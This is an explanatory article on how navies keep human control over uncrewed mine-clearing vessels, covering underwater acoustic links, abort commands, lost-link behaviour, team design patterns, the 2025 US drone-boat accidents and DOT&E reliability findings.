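A permission rule works only if the vessel's request reaches a person and the answer gets back in time, which often doesn't happen under water. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial off the Italian coast in November 2025 in which an underwater vehicle sent 100 short messages to another 120 metres away, and 98 arrived. When the vehicles were 960 metres apart, 9 arrived. People therefore exercise much of their control over a submerged vessel before it dives, through the limits and instructions they give it.

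### Why radio fails

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave drives electric currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. NICT, Japan's communications research institute, puts the conductivity of seawater at about 4 siemens per metre, compared with practically zero for air. The loss also grows with frequency. Kitsul, in *Wait, Wi-Fi Doesn’t Work Underwater?!*, gives the usual formula for the attenuation per metre:

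α = √(πσμ₀*f*)

Here σ is the conductivity of the water, μ₀ is a physical constant and *f* is the frequency. In seawater, a signal at 1 megahertz, roughly where AM radio stations broadcast, loses 99.96 percent of its power per metre. A signal at 10 kilohertz loses about 55 percent per metre, so a trace of it remains at a depth of 10 metres. Wi-Fi and satellite links use far higher frequencies and fade almost immediately.

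Very low frequency radio waves get through water but carry at most about 3 kilobits per second, according to Kitsul. Sending them requires an enormous aerial. A navy can send a short order to a submarine this way, but a small mine-clearing vehicle couldn't carry the aerial needed to send a reply.

### Sound, light and cables

Sound travels much further than radio in seawater. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports that acoustic modems, which convert data to sound and back, reach up to 20 kilometres. The data rate falls with distance because water absorbs high frequencies fastest. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists rates of up to 100 kilobits per second within a kilometre, about 20 kilobits per second between 1 and 5 kilometres, and only tens to hundreds of bits per second at the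 low frequencies used over tens of kilometres.

Sound is also slow, at about 1,500 metres per second, and it bounces off the surface and the seabed, so a receiver gets several overlapping copies of each message. The Italian trial took place in water about 108 metres deep, with both vehicles in the top 25 metres. Cosimo and colleagues tried to improve the link by moving both vehicles to the depth where sound travelled slowest, because sound tends to get trapped in a layer there. With the vehicles about 1 kilometre apart, the number of messages received rose from 15 to 17 in one run and from 9 to 15 in another, which could easily be chance. The number fell from 98 to 59 at 120 metres apart, and from 78 to 35 at 265 metres.

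The paper's own counts don't support its description of the short-range differences as negligible. The modems worked best when the vehicles were stern to stern, and nobody controlled which way the vehicles faced, so their headings may explain the drop. In a simulation that used the water conditions measured during the trial, changing depth removed more than 95 percent of the losses at 1,000 metres, far more than it did at sea. A navy that relied on such a simulation to plan its abort commands would overestimate how many would get through.

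Under water, light carries far more data than sound, but over far shorter distances. One commercial modem listed in the *Smart Ocean* survey sends 10 megabits per second over up to 50 metres. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres in the best conditions. Murky water scatters the beam and many systems need careful aiming, so an optical link suits a vehicle sending its data to a boat beside it better than one searching a muddy harbour approach.

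A fibre-optic tether carries signals through a cable instead of through the water. It can carry live video with no noticeable delay, so an operator can steer a disposal vehicle up to an object and look at it. But the vehicle can go only as far as its cable, and the cable can snag on a wreck or wrap around a propeller. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes an attempt to replace a tether with an acoustic link for these reasons. The modem offered several message formats, and the one with the fewest errors on a poor link was not the fastest. It would make sense to send an abort command in the more reliable format and images in the faster one.

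### Buoys and relay boats

Navies can also shorten the underwater part of the link with a surface buoy, which passes messages between an acoustic modem below the waterline and a radio above it. In the Italian trial, an operator aboard a research ship connected to the buoy over Wi-Fi, listened in on the vehicles and sent the command to change depth. The range of the Wi-Fi link limited how far the vehicles could go.

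A relay boat does the same job and can follow the vehicle. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a test in a Scottish sea loch, where a small uncrewed boat relayed commands to a vehicle surveying the seabed. Operators at a separate site with no acoustic modem could start the mission and ask the vehicle about its progress while it was submerged. If the boat stays within about 100 metres of the vehicle, sound takes less than a tenth of a second to arrive, and most messages should get through.

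An uncrewed boat can also carry the tether. VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), an interview published by the manufacturer, describes one that lowers, operates and recovers a tethered disposal vehicle while the operators stay over the horizon. The US Navy has tried a similar arrangement with its own boat, which searched with sonar and then released a Barracuda on one trip. A Navy official quoted by ExecutiveGov called that test an example of supervisory control.

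A relay boat gives an operator live video at long range, but if the radio link between the boat and the mother ship fails, the operator loses contact with the disposal vehicle even if its tether is intact. The boat must also enter the minefield, where a mine or an enemy can destroy it.

### What fits through a slow link

Suppose a vehicle 10 kilometres from its mother ship has an acoustic link that carries 1,000 bits per second and never loses a message. These assumptions are optimistic for that distance at sea, although some modems are faster.

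A 64-byte status report takes half a second to send, a 10-kilobyte image takes 80 seconds, and a gigabyte of sonar data would take about 93 days. Sound also needs about 7 seconds to travel each way, so even an operator's immediate reply reaches the vehicle at least 13 seconds after it sent the report. At 3 knots, the vehicle has moved 20 metres by then. That delay is too long for steering around an obstacle, but an operator can still easily approve the destruction of a mine on the seabed.

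A navy should therefore send small clips of suspicious objects, not the whole survey. At one byte per pixel, an uncompressed clip of 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Moore and colleagues' software scores, takes almost nine minutes to send. Compressing it to 10 kilobytes saves seven minutes but may blur the edge of a shadow that would have let the operator recognize the object as a boulder.

Lost messages make the wait much longer. The Italian vehicles sent 100 messages of 64 bytes in about eight and a half minutes. At that pace, a 10-kilobyte image takes 13 minutes if every message arrives. If only 9 percent arrive and the vehicle keeps resending the missing ones, it takes about two and a half hours. The researchers weren't trying to send images, and a system designed for that would do better.

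Surfacing to send data by radio is often quicker. *System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (2022), a paper from a project on robotic boats, reports a measured Wi-Fi speed of 50 megabits per second between antennas up to 100 metres apart. At that rate, the gigabyte that would take 93 days to send under water takes less than three minutes. This is why operators commonly study sonar images after the search vehicle returns.

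The most demanding control setting in the Australian survey required permission for every detonation and monitoring every hour. Between hourly checks, a vehicle moving at 3 knots travels 3 nautical miles, and if it searches a strip 100 metres wide, it covers more than half a square kilometre of seabed. The navy would learn from an hourly report roughly where the vehicle is and whether it is working properly, but without the permission rule, it could learn of a detonation up to an hour after it happened.

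### Limits set before launch

Planners can set a vehicle's search area, its depth and the time after which it may no longer detonate. The vehicle's computer enforces these limits, so they work without a communications link.

The three limits aren't equally dependable. A pressure sensor measures depth directly and a clock measures time, but satellite navigation relies on radio signals, so it stops working when the vehicle dives. Cosimo and colleagues knew their vehicles' positions only at the moment of submerging, and currents may have carried them some distance afterwards. Better vehicles estimate their position by tracking their own motion, but the error grows as they travel. If the estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, it will be off by about 330 metres after six hours at 3 knots. An error that large could lead a vehicle to detonate a charge within 100 metres of a seabed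 cable even if a planner had forbidden it.

The forbidden zone should therefore grow with the time since the vehicle last fixed its position, or the vehicle should surface for a new fix before it works near a cable. The vehicle can also compare its sonar images with features from an earlier survey. For a charted wreck, which is hard to mistake on sonar, this comparison may work better than relying on coordinates.

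Time limits on the vehicle's authority to detonate deserve more attention than they get. The authority expires before the planners' knowledge becomes outdated, even if the communication link fails.

### Permission and abort commands

A vessel can wait for permission, or it can announce what it is about to do and proceed unless somebody objects. With a perfect link, both arrangements let a person prevent a detonation. With a bad link, a vessel that waits for permission may miss a "yes", in which case it leaves the mine where it is and asks again, but a vessel that proceeds by default may miss a "no" and set off the charge. On the link that delivered 9 messages in 100, a single "no" would fail to arrive 91 times in 100, and the operator might never receive the announcement.

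Repeating a command makes it more likely to get through. In the Italian trial, the lead vehicle repeated its command every five seconds. If each attempt had an independent 9 percent chance of arriving, it would take 49 attempts, or about four minutes, to be 99 percent sure of getting through. In practice, failures come in clusters, because a vehicle in a spot that sound doesn't reach will miss every repeat. The lead vehicle therefore rose almost to the surface and sent the command repeatedly from different depths on the way down.

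An abort command is thus a strong safeguard for a tethered vehicle and a weak one for a vehicle several kilometres away. A long countdown makes it stronger. For example, a vessel could announce a detonation half an hour in advance, but it still shouldn't treat silence as consent unless the operator has confirmed receiving the announcement.

A delayed approval can also be dangerous. If an operator approves a detonation at noon and the message reaches the vessel at one o'clock, a diver may have entered the water in between. Each approval should apply to one contact and expire after a few minutes. The vessel should also confirm that it has received an abort command, because otherwise the operator doesn't know whether it is safe to send anyone near.

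### When the link is lost

Lost-link behaviour is what the vessel does when it can no longer reach its operator. The designer first has to decide when a link counts as lost, which is harder under water than in the air. Suppose the mother ship sends a short signal every minute and 15 percent of the signals normally arrive. The vessel then has a 20 percent chance of receiving nothing for ten minutes even when the link is working normally. Silence would be good evidence of a fault only after about half an hour.

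Once the vehicle has concluded that the link is gone, it can wait, surface, return or make its charge safe.

Waiting gives the link time to recover and keeps the vehicle where people expect it, but it also drains the battery, and a current may carry the vehicle away. Stopping can also create risks. In May 2025, when the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. According to Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which draws on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

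Surfacing restores satellite navigation and radio, but a small object at the surface is easy to hit. In August 2024 a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot drone boat collecting water samples for an American government agency. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, puts the loss at $186,000. A surfaced underwater vehicle would be lower in the water than that boat and harder to see. In wartime, surfacing might also reveal the clearance operation.

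If the vehicle returns, the crew can recover it and its data, and engineers can find out what went wrong. But the route home may cross unsearched water, and the vehicle needs enough battery for the trip. A vehicle carrying an explosive charge would also approach its own crew when they know least about its condition.

Making safe means locking the charge so that it can't explode. It should come first, because it can be combined with any of the other three and prevents the worst outcome of each. If the vehicle sinks, however, the navy has a locked but live charge on the seabed that somebody must recover or destroy.

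What the vehicle should do next depends on the place. In a closed lane with a friendly boat nearby, it might lock its charge, wait half an hour, surface and signal for help. Under a busy shipping route, it would do better to stay submerged and travel to an agreed meeting point. Planners can choose between these responses before each mission, just as they choose the search area.

| Control | Does it work without a link? | Main weakness |
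|---|---|---|
| Depth and time limits | Yes | They can't take account of news after launch |
| Area limits | Yes | The vehicle's estimate of its position drifts |
| Approval of one contact before launch | Yes | The vehicle may find the wrong object |
| Approval of an image during the mission | No, but the vehicle can wait or surface | Images are slow to send |
| Tethered vehicle with live video | No | The cable limits range and can break |
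| Abort command | No | It may arrive late or not at all |
| Lost-link behaviour | Yes | Planners must guess which response will be safest |

### Patterns for dividing control

Researchers on military robots have tried to turn such choices into reusable designs called team design patterns, which describe who does what, and when, in a team of people and machines. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sets out five. Boshuijzen-van Burken also led the Australian submarine study.

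In real-time control, one person sees what the robot sees and directs it as it acts, as when an operator steers a tethered disposal vehicle by video. In distributed real-time control, several people share the task, and each needs only part of the information as long as the group has all of it. In a minehunting crew, one person might drive the relay boat while another reads the sonar and a commander knows where the divers are.

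In prior control, a person gives the machine precise instructions, which it carries out hours or even days later. The paper gives underwater operation as one reason to use this pattern. Prior control replaces awareness of the present situation with "anticipatory awareness", the ability to foresee every morally important thing that could happen on the mission. If something unforeseen happens, the person may lose control.

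The paper's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to two hours looking for a type of radar and attacks when it finds one. The paper counts the Harpy as under human control because the person who launches it only has to foresee what could happen within two hours and wouldn't use it over a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably disagree, because no person chooses which radar it attacks.

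In goal-based control, a person gives the machine a goal and its software chooses the actions. The person must then foresee the circumstances and understand how the software will behave in them. The paper describes a fictional small drone that uses a photograph of a face to hunt people. It fails this test because its operator couldn't predict how it would respond to a lookalike or a bystander.

The Australian submarine's default design seems closer to goal-based control than to prior control, because its software selects the objects to destroy. A planner would need to know how the software treats oil drums, half-buried cylinders and unfamiliar seabeds, which is difficult. If an operator instead selects the contacts to destroy from an earlier survey, the mission is under prior control and the planner has much less to predict.

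In the last pattern, human-machine teaming, people and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work separately. In 2025 van Diggelen and the other two researchers thought that software wasn't yet capable enough for this. More capable software would still be limited to messages that an acoustic modem can carry.

They advise designers to move to a later pattern only for a compelling reason, because each is harder to build and test and makes responsibility harder to assign. This is a reason to use a tether for minehunting wherever one will reach.

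### What soldiers wanted from a robot

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project on what people in such a team want. Eight Dutch soldiers carried out a virtual-reality mission on a treadmill. The scenario began with an explosion in a block of flats in an invented country. Teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots had to find victims and gather intelligence on possible attackers. The researchers included situations in which the robot was out of sight or had lost its connection.

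Several soldiers considered human control important but didn't want to exercise it by approving many of the robot's actions. The researchers therefore added a design requirement to limit communication, and suggested setting instructions in advance as one way to meet it. Soldiers also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing.

These two wishes are hard to satisfy together under water, where the vehicle is always out of sight. With limits set in advance, the operator doesn't face a stream of requests but also gets no news. A 64-byte status message every few minutes might satisfy both wishes, since it uses almost none of the link's capacity and requires nothing from the operator.

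The same soldiers returned a week later for a workshop based on value sensitive design to discuss the values at stake in the mission. They wanted robots to help while people stayed responsible, and they valued training, reliability and trust that builds slowly. They also noted that missions rarely go to plan. The researchers concluded that planners should work through "what-if" scenarios and give the robot instructions for each.

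For a minehunter, such instructions might cover a fishing boat overhead, a second object beside the mine, or a current stronger than forecast. Writing them is tedious, but it forces planners to notice situations they had overlooked.

The exercise is useful for requirements but is weak evidence that control set in advance works. The researchers hadn't yet chosen a team design pattern, so they didn't compare this kind of control with live supervision. Eight soldiers, none of whom was hunting mines, reported how much control they felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had.

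In the chapter, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues also distinguish between carrying out a decision and making one, which bears on mine clearance. They see a spectrum between the two, with no clear boundary. They say a guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they fired it, but they are less sure about a naval mine programmed to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or an uncrewed boat programmed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat.

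### How many vessels can one person supervise?

Neither of the two papers on team design gives the number of vessels a team can supervise, and the examples suggest fewer than the word "swarm" implies. Each Reaper, a large American drone aircraft, has a pilot and a sensor operator, and often a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. In 2025 a team of engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, tracked a single drone boat across the Atlantic. Experimental systems attract more watchers than routine ones, so the number of people per vessel should fall as the systems become routine.

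The number of vessels one operator can supervise depends on how often each vessel needs a person and for how long. If every vessel sends ten requests an hour and each request takes a minute to judge, six vessels fill the operator's hour. Requests don't arrive evenly, though, so a queue would build up. With three vessels, the operator is busy half the time and can usually answer promptly.

Under water, the capacity of the acoustic link may limit supervision more than the operator's time does. Ten vehicles sharing one acoustic channel of 1,000 bits per second could send at most 45 ten-kilobyte images an hour, while an operator who needs a minute for each image could judge 60 an hour. With relay boats and fast radio links, the operator's time becomes the limit again. A navy that buys better communications may therefore need more operators, unless it also improves the software so that fewer contacts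 need a decision.

Faults make these calculations unreliable because they can affect many vessels at once. One person might comfortably watch 30 working boats, but when the drone boats in the May 2025 exercise stopped responding, people took all night to bring them in. For safety, the number of vessels should depend on how many the crew can recover if they fail together.

People also make mistakes in supervising a vessel when little is happening. According to Swanson, the American investigators of the Lake Erie collision faulted how people monitored the drone boat. In October 2026, they issued six recommendations for making such vessels easier to notice and safer to operate.

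### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 show how control can fail even with a good link. The boats were small, fast surface craft, not mine vessels. The US Navy was testing them for its drone fleet, and they operated on the surface, where radio works.

On 23 June a support boat was towing one of the drones out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when asked whether it came from a person or a fault.

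According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was tied to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side as it pulled against the tow line, and the captain had no way to take control of it. After the capsize, the drone turned back towards him, and another towboat had to move between them.

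In July a drone boat stalled during a different test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side at speed, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters published video of the collision in August and cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment.

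The June accident is the more instructive of the two for mine clearance. The keep-away rule was a sensible safety feature that became dangerous in a situation its designers presumably hadn't considered. A disposal vehicle with a similar rule could thrash about at the end of its recovery line. Lost-link behaviour needs the same scrutiny, because an instruction to return to the ship could be dangerous when the vehicle is already alongside and a crewman is leaning over it.

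The accident also shows that a safety lock is weak if a remote message can remove it. Afterwards, the Navy's programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Nobody can press a button or read a display on a vehicle 40 metres down, so a mine-disposal vehicle needs built-in protection. One option is to combine a pin that the crew pulls at launch with a pressure switch that keeps the charge locked near the surface, where the crew and most other boats are. No single message from an operator could then arm the charge while the vehicle was on deck or under tow.

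## How reliable are these vessels, and what makes them more so?

Time limits, locks and abort commands are useful only on a vessel that works. Four times during tests in 2015, breakdowns left the crew of an American warship unable to steer a minehunting vehicle already in the water, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The Navy cancelled that vehicle in 2016. Its replacement, an uncrewed boat, was available only 29 percent of the time when the Navy tested it as a minesweeper in 2021. The Navy says it has since fixed the boat's faults, but DOT&E's latest report still relies on the old tests.

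### Running, sensing and clearing

A vessel can leave a lane unsafe even if it keeps running and all its sensors work. In November 2019, the US Navy assessed its sweep boat from a site on the Florida coast. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* reports that the boat's noise generator broke down at some point and nobody noticed until the assessment was over. In a real minefield, the Navy could have recorded the lane as swept while mines that respond to noise were still live.

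The boat also sometimes cleared fewer mines than planned because the planning figures were inaccurate, which repairs to the boat could not have fixed. These figures include the width of the strip that the boat sweeps and the chance that a given mine will respond.

DOT&E judges systems on suitability and effectiveness. Suitability means a crew can keep the system working in service, so it depends on how often things break and how long repairs take. Effectiveness means the system does its job in realistic conditions, which depends partly on how well its sensors perform.

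### The chance of finishing a mission

Engineers usually measure how often a machine breaks by its mean time between failures, *M*, which is its operating hours divided by its number of failures. If the vessel is equally likely to fail at any moment, the chance that it fails in a short stretch of time is the length of that stretch divided by *M*. Multiplying the chances of getting through every stretch of a mission of *t* hours gives the chance of completing it without a failure:

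*P* = exp(−*t*/*M*)

A vessel that averages 20 hours between failures has a 37 percent chance of running for 20 hours without one, and a 30 percent chance of completing a 24-hour mission. With an average of 100 hours between failures, the chance of completing the mission rises to 79 percent. A 90 percent chance requires an average of about 228 hours.

The formula is a simplification. New machines often fail because of manufacturing faults, and old ones because parts wear out. Launching and recovering a vessel can also damage it, however short the mission, so ten short missions may damage it more than one long one.

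A commander also needs the vessel to be ready when the order comes. Availability is the share of time that it is ready, or *M*/(*M* + *R*), where *R* is the average time out of action after a failure. A boat that runs for 20 hours between failures and then spends 49 hours out of action has an availability of 29 percent, the same as the sweep boat. Halving either the time out of action or the failure rate would raise that to 45 percent. But only halving the failure rate would help the boat finish a mission it had started, by raising its chance of completing 24 hours from 30 to 55 percent.

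### What a spare adds

Suppose that a vessel averages 100 hours between failures and that half of its failures come from the battery. The battery then has an 89 percent chance of lasting 24 hours, as does the rest of the vessel, so the whole vessel has a 79 percent chance. A second battery that can power the vessel alone raises this to 88 percent. A third would add only about one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining failures would come from other parts.

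A second battery is a spare only if the vessel can finish the mission without it. If the designer uses it to double the length of the mission, the vessel needs both batteries and has one more part that can fail. The extra batteries in the Australian survey could have been there as spares or to lengthen the mission.

Two batteries can also fail together, for instance when water gets into the compartment they share. If half of all battery failures have a shared cause like this, adding a second battery reduces the chance of losing power during the mission from 11 percent to 6 percent, rather than to about 1 percent if the batteries failed independently.

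The same problem affects sensors. Two sensors that each miss 10 percent of mines would together miss only 1 percent if their misses were unrelated. But if half of the mines the first sensor misses are buried in mud that neither can penetrate, the pair will miss about 5 percent. A second sensor that works on a different principle therefore usually helps more than another copy of the first.

Whole vessels can also share a cause of failure, because they depend on the same mother ship. DOT&E reported that in the 2015 tests, faults in the engines, water jets and related systems of the warship *Independence* stopped it from launching and recovering minehunting vehicles on 15 of its 58 days at sea. The last two rows of the table assume that a mother ship is out of action as often as this and the vessels otherwise fail independently.

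| Arrangement | Chance that at least one vessel completes 24 hours |
|---|---|
| One vessel, 20 hours between failures | 30% |
| Two vessels, 20 hours between failures | 51% |
| One vessel, 100 hours between failures | 79% |
| Two vessels, 100 hours between failures | 95% |
| One vessel, 100 hours, unreliable ship | 58% |
| Two vessels, 100 hours, unreliable ship | 71% |

Two good vessels on the unreliable ship do worse than one good vessel on a ship that always works.

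Ethan Connell, who studies mine warfare at George Mason University, listed three such shared weak points on the current American ships for Military Times in March 2026: the lift that moves underwater vehicles between the ship's bays, the crane that puts the boats in the water, and the tow hook on the boats. "There's no backup," he said. The boats can also operate from shore, so a navy with a friendly coast nearby can work around a broken lift or crane, but not a broken tow hook.

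### A minehunter that failed every 18 hours

The Remote Minehunting System, a programme that the US Navy began in 1993 and cancelled in 2016, has an unusually detailed public record. Its diesel-powered vehicle travelled mostly submerged and towed a sonar. Today's boat is a different machine, although it tows a later version of the same sonar.

USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems with LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015) reported that the Navy required the system to average 75 hours between mission failures. That would have given it a 73 percent chance of running for 24 hours without one. In tests between September 2014 and August 2015, it ran for 568 hours and failed 31 times, or once every 18.3 hours on average. At that rate, its chance of lasting 24 hours was 27 percent.

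The last and longest of these tests took place aboard *Independence*. The crew launched a vehicle 24 times and recovered it 18 times. Fifteen launches, or 63 percent, yielded at least some of the expected data. The vehicles spent about nine hours away from the ship per launch, and the system failed about every 16 hours. With these numbers, the formula predicts that 55 percent of missions would pass without a failure. That is reasonably close to 63 percent, given that a vehicle could fail late in a mission and still bring back some data.

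Four vehicles together averaged five hours of minehunting a week. DOT&E calculated that, at that pace, the Navy would have needed every vehicle it planned to buy for 24 mine packages to search the area it had expected one ship to cover. Even with a second vehicle aboard, which the Navy counted as a spare, the ship averaged only 3.5 days at sea before it lost all minehunting ability, needed outside help or had to return to port. None of the four vehicles worked during three periods totalling 19 days.

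The faults included hydraulic failures, fuel problems, a faulty mast latch and damaged launching gear. Extra batteries would have done little about any of them. Radio links also failed repeatedly. Once, the crew lost contact with a vehicle while launching it, couldn't finish the launch or bring it back aboard, and returned to port with it hanging from the crane.

Some missions also went wrong after the search had succeeded. Operators marked the same mine more than once, and the software meant to merge the duplicates didn't always do so. In most of these cases, the crew kept making attack runs against a mine they had already destroyed.

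The vehicle also had limited radio range, so it had to stay within line of sight of the ship to identify objects on the seabed. In a long channel, the Navy would have had to clear a series of safe areas for the ship to wait in, which DOT&E estimated would nearly triple the time needed.

The vehicle's maker, Lockheed Martin, blamed problems integrating it with the rest of the package, according to USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs* (2016). The faults in the ship and its launching gear give this some support. But DOT&E attributed 15 of the 17 mission failures in the last test to the vehicle itself.

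The Navy and DOT&E had also disagreed about how to calculate reliability. After tests of an earlier version in 2013, the Navy reported 192.5 hours between failures, while DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same tests. The Navy had included time that operators spent studying sonar data when the vehicle wasn't in the water, and had left out several failures that ended missions. The vehicle's chance of completing 24 hours was 88 percent by the Navy's figure and 46 percent by DOT&E's. DOT&E's figure was generous too, because it counted only failures that the crew couldn't repair.

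In 2015 the Navy accepted that the vehicles failed often but maintained that they could still do their job. DOT&E reported in 2016 that the Navy had then concluded, after a review, that relying on measurements from shore-based tests had given "a false sense" of the vehicles' maturity.

### The sweep boat

The replacement boat also had trouble with the ship. In October 2020, a faulty crane prevented the Navy from completing the planned launches and recoveries. The next spring, crews tested the boat from a littoral combat ship off southern California. According to DOT&E, maintenance problems and a shortage of practice targets limited them to about half of the planned runs in shallow water.

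In 2022, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a more detailed version of that report, which the Pentagon had withheld from the public. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Controlled’ report paints rough picture for Navy’s unmanned mine-clearing vessel* (2022), the boat and the ship's launch and recovery gear had problems throughout the tests. Maintainers could do only limited repairs, partly because their manuals were inadequate, and sometimes needed outside experts.

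In June 2022, DOT&E gave the Pentagon a classified report on the boat. According to the report's public summary, the boat had swept some of the simulated mines as designed but was "not operationally suitable". The boat's availability aboard ship was 0.29, well below the Navy's minimum. DOT&E noted that the Navy nevertheless declared initial operational capability in July, meaning it considered the boat ready for its first trained users.

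Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who ran the programme office, answered the criticism in January 2023. He called DOT&E's account fair but said the Navy had gone through each fault and changed the boat. He told Defense Daily and other reporters that tests in August 2022 then showed "a marked improvement", with no significant repeats of the faults. Most of the faults came from the design of the test boats built by Textron. Bollinger was to build the production boats, with the corrections included from the start.

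DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 says that the sweep system "remains not operationally suitable", but it cites the June 2022 report as its evidence, so it isn't a new assessment of the Bollinger boats. Moton's answer doesn't establish how good those boats are either, because a marked improvement on 29 percent could mean 45 percent or 90 percent.

### Missing data on the rest of the package

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E could not determine whether the American mine countermeasures package as a whole was effective or suitable. The main gap concerns the laser and the neutraliser that helicopters carry. The Navy put both into service in 2016 without completing operational tests. It has since supplied data from their use in the fleet, but too little for DOT&E to reach a conclusion, and it doesn't intend to run the missing performance test.

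There is too little data to judge whether the package works, but the most recent evidence on the helicopter systems was poor, and they matter a great deal to the mission. Even if the boat tows its sonar perfectly, a broken neutraliser leaves the ship with no way to destroy the mines the sonar finds.

In 2018 the DoD Inspector General, in *Acquisition of the Navy’s Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*, criticised the Navy for declaring three systems operational before showing that they were effective and suitable. The requirements for two of them, the laser and the neutraliser, defined initial operational capability as the successful completion of operational testing, but the memoranda declaring that capability acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. The neutraliser couldn't reach mines moored close to the surface, which made up most of the mines expected in some likely scenarios.

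The third system, COBRA, was a sensor carried by an uncrewed helicopter to find mines on beaches. The Navy changed its target date for declaring COBRA operational five times, then declared it operational on the last possible day, after one of five test periods. The inspector general concluded that the Navy did this to avoid changing the date again. According to DOT&E, COBRA left the mine package in fiscal 2024, along with Knifefish, an underwater vehicle meant to find buried mines.

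The Navy rejected the inspector general's finding. It said the systems had met or exceeded their main requirements in tests and that delaying purchases would slow the replacement of its old ships. Quoting the national defence strategy, it said it wanted "performance at the speed of relevance". Officials also argued that the best way to find the systems' weaknesses was to give them to training squadrons, and that the squadrons had reported no problems with the laser or neutraliser.

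Sailors find faults that engineers miss, so the Navy had a reasonable case for giving them the equipment early. But this approach requires someone to record how long the equipment ran, when it failed and which mines it missed. Nearly a decade after the Navy fielded the two helicopter systems, DOT&E still didn't have enough of that information.

The Navy also had a reason to declare the package ready. By law, it couldn't retire its old minehunters and mine-clearing helicopters until it had fielded a sufficient replacement, according to Military Times' *Navy nears operational capability on LCS counter mine mission package* (2023). The Navy declared initial operational capability in March 2023, before operational testing was complete, according to DOT&E.

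### Retiring the crewed ships first

The four minehunters that the US Navy retired in Bahrain in 2025 had each served for more than 30 years. The Secretary of the Navy certified that littoral combat ships with the mine package, together with the Navy's other mine clearance units, met the requirements in the Middle East. But when Iran reportedly began laying mines in March 2026, none of the three littoral combat ships that replaced the minehunters was in the Gulf. *Canberra* was in the Indian Ocean, and the other two were visiting Singapore.

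The best argument for switching to uncrewed vessels is that a traditional minehunter takes its crew into the minefield. A Navy official quoted in *The US Navy decommissioned Middle East minesweepers last year* (2026) said the new package works "at a safer distance from minefields". If an uncrewed boat hits a mine, the navy loses a boat but no crew. Less reliable systems can therefore still be the better choice if the navy can afford enough of them.

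At 29 percent availability, a navy would need nine boats to have a 95 percent chance that at least one was ready, even if they failed independently. The US Navy had nine of these boats in total in July 2025. If the production boats are available 70 percent of the time, three would be enough.

Retired officers disagree about whether the replacement is good enough. Captain Anthony Cowden told Military Times that a system could reach initial operational capability and still sweep only a tenth as well as the old ships. Captain Sam Howard, who once commanded a minehunter, thinks the uncrewed systems lack endurance and that automation can't yet match crews. Connell pointed to trials off southern California in which the equipment both overcounted and undercounted mines, although the water was clear.

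Captain Mike Sparks, who commanded *Dextrous*, one of the ships retired in Bahrain, was sceptical of the new technology at first but now expects it to succeed. People also doubted his minehunter in the early 2000s, and its crew proved it could do the job. He recalled using equipment in the rivers of Iraq that had not been designed for rivers.

The critics' concerns about endurance and testing are reasonable, but none of those quoted gave an availability figure for the old ships. Military Times credits American minesweepers with clearing more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War. That record is strong, but it doesn't show how often a 30-year-old ship was ready for sea in 2025. Sparks's experience suggests that crews can, with time, make imperfect equipment work, which is a reason to let them learn on the new system while the old ships are still in service.

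Ceder (2026) pointed out in *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* that the US Navy has kept four old minehunters of the same class in Sasebo, Japan, and had other ways to counter mines. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the Navy might have to send those ships or ask allies for help. The later clearance at Hormuz doesn't settle the dispute about the package, because divers also took part.

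On 1 December 2026 Matthew Savill of RUSI, a defence research institute, told MPs that the Royal Navy had "zero minehunters" in the Gulf. The last had left about a year earlier. Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters* reports that Britain instead relies on uncrewed systems that Savill described as experimental, and that it had converted a support ship into a mother ship during the year. Savill called the conversion a "crisis response" rather than a full long-term capability.

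According to Savill, Britain lacked the resources to meet its commitments and had presented its smaller presence in the Gulf as a change of strategy, with more emphasis on training and shorter deployments. If he is right, the withdrawal is poor evidence that uncrewed systems were ready to take over.

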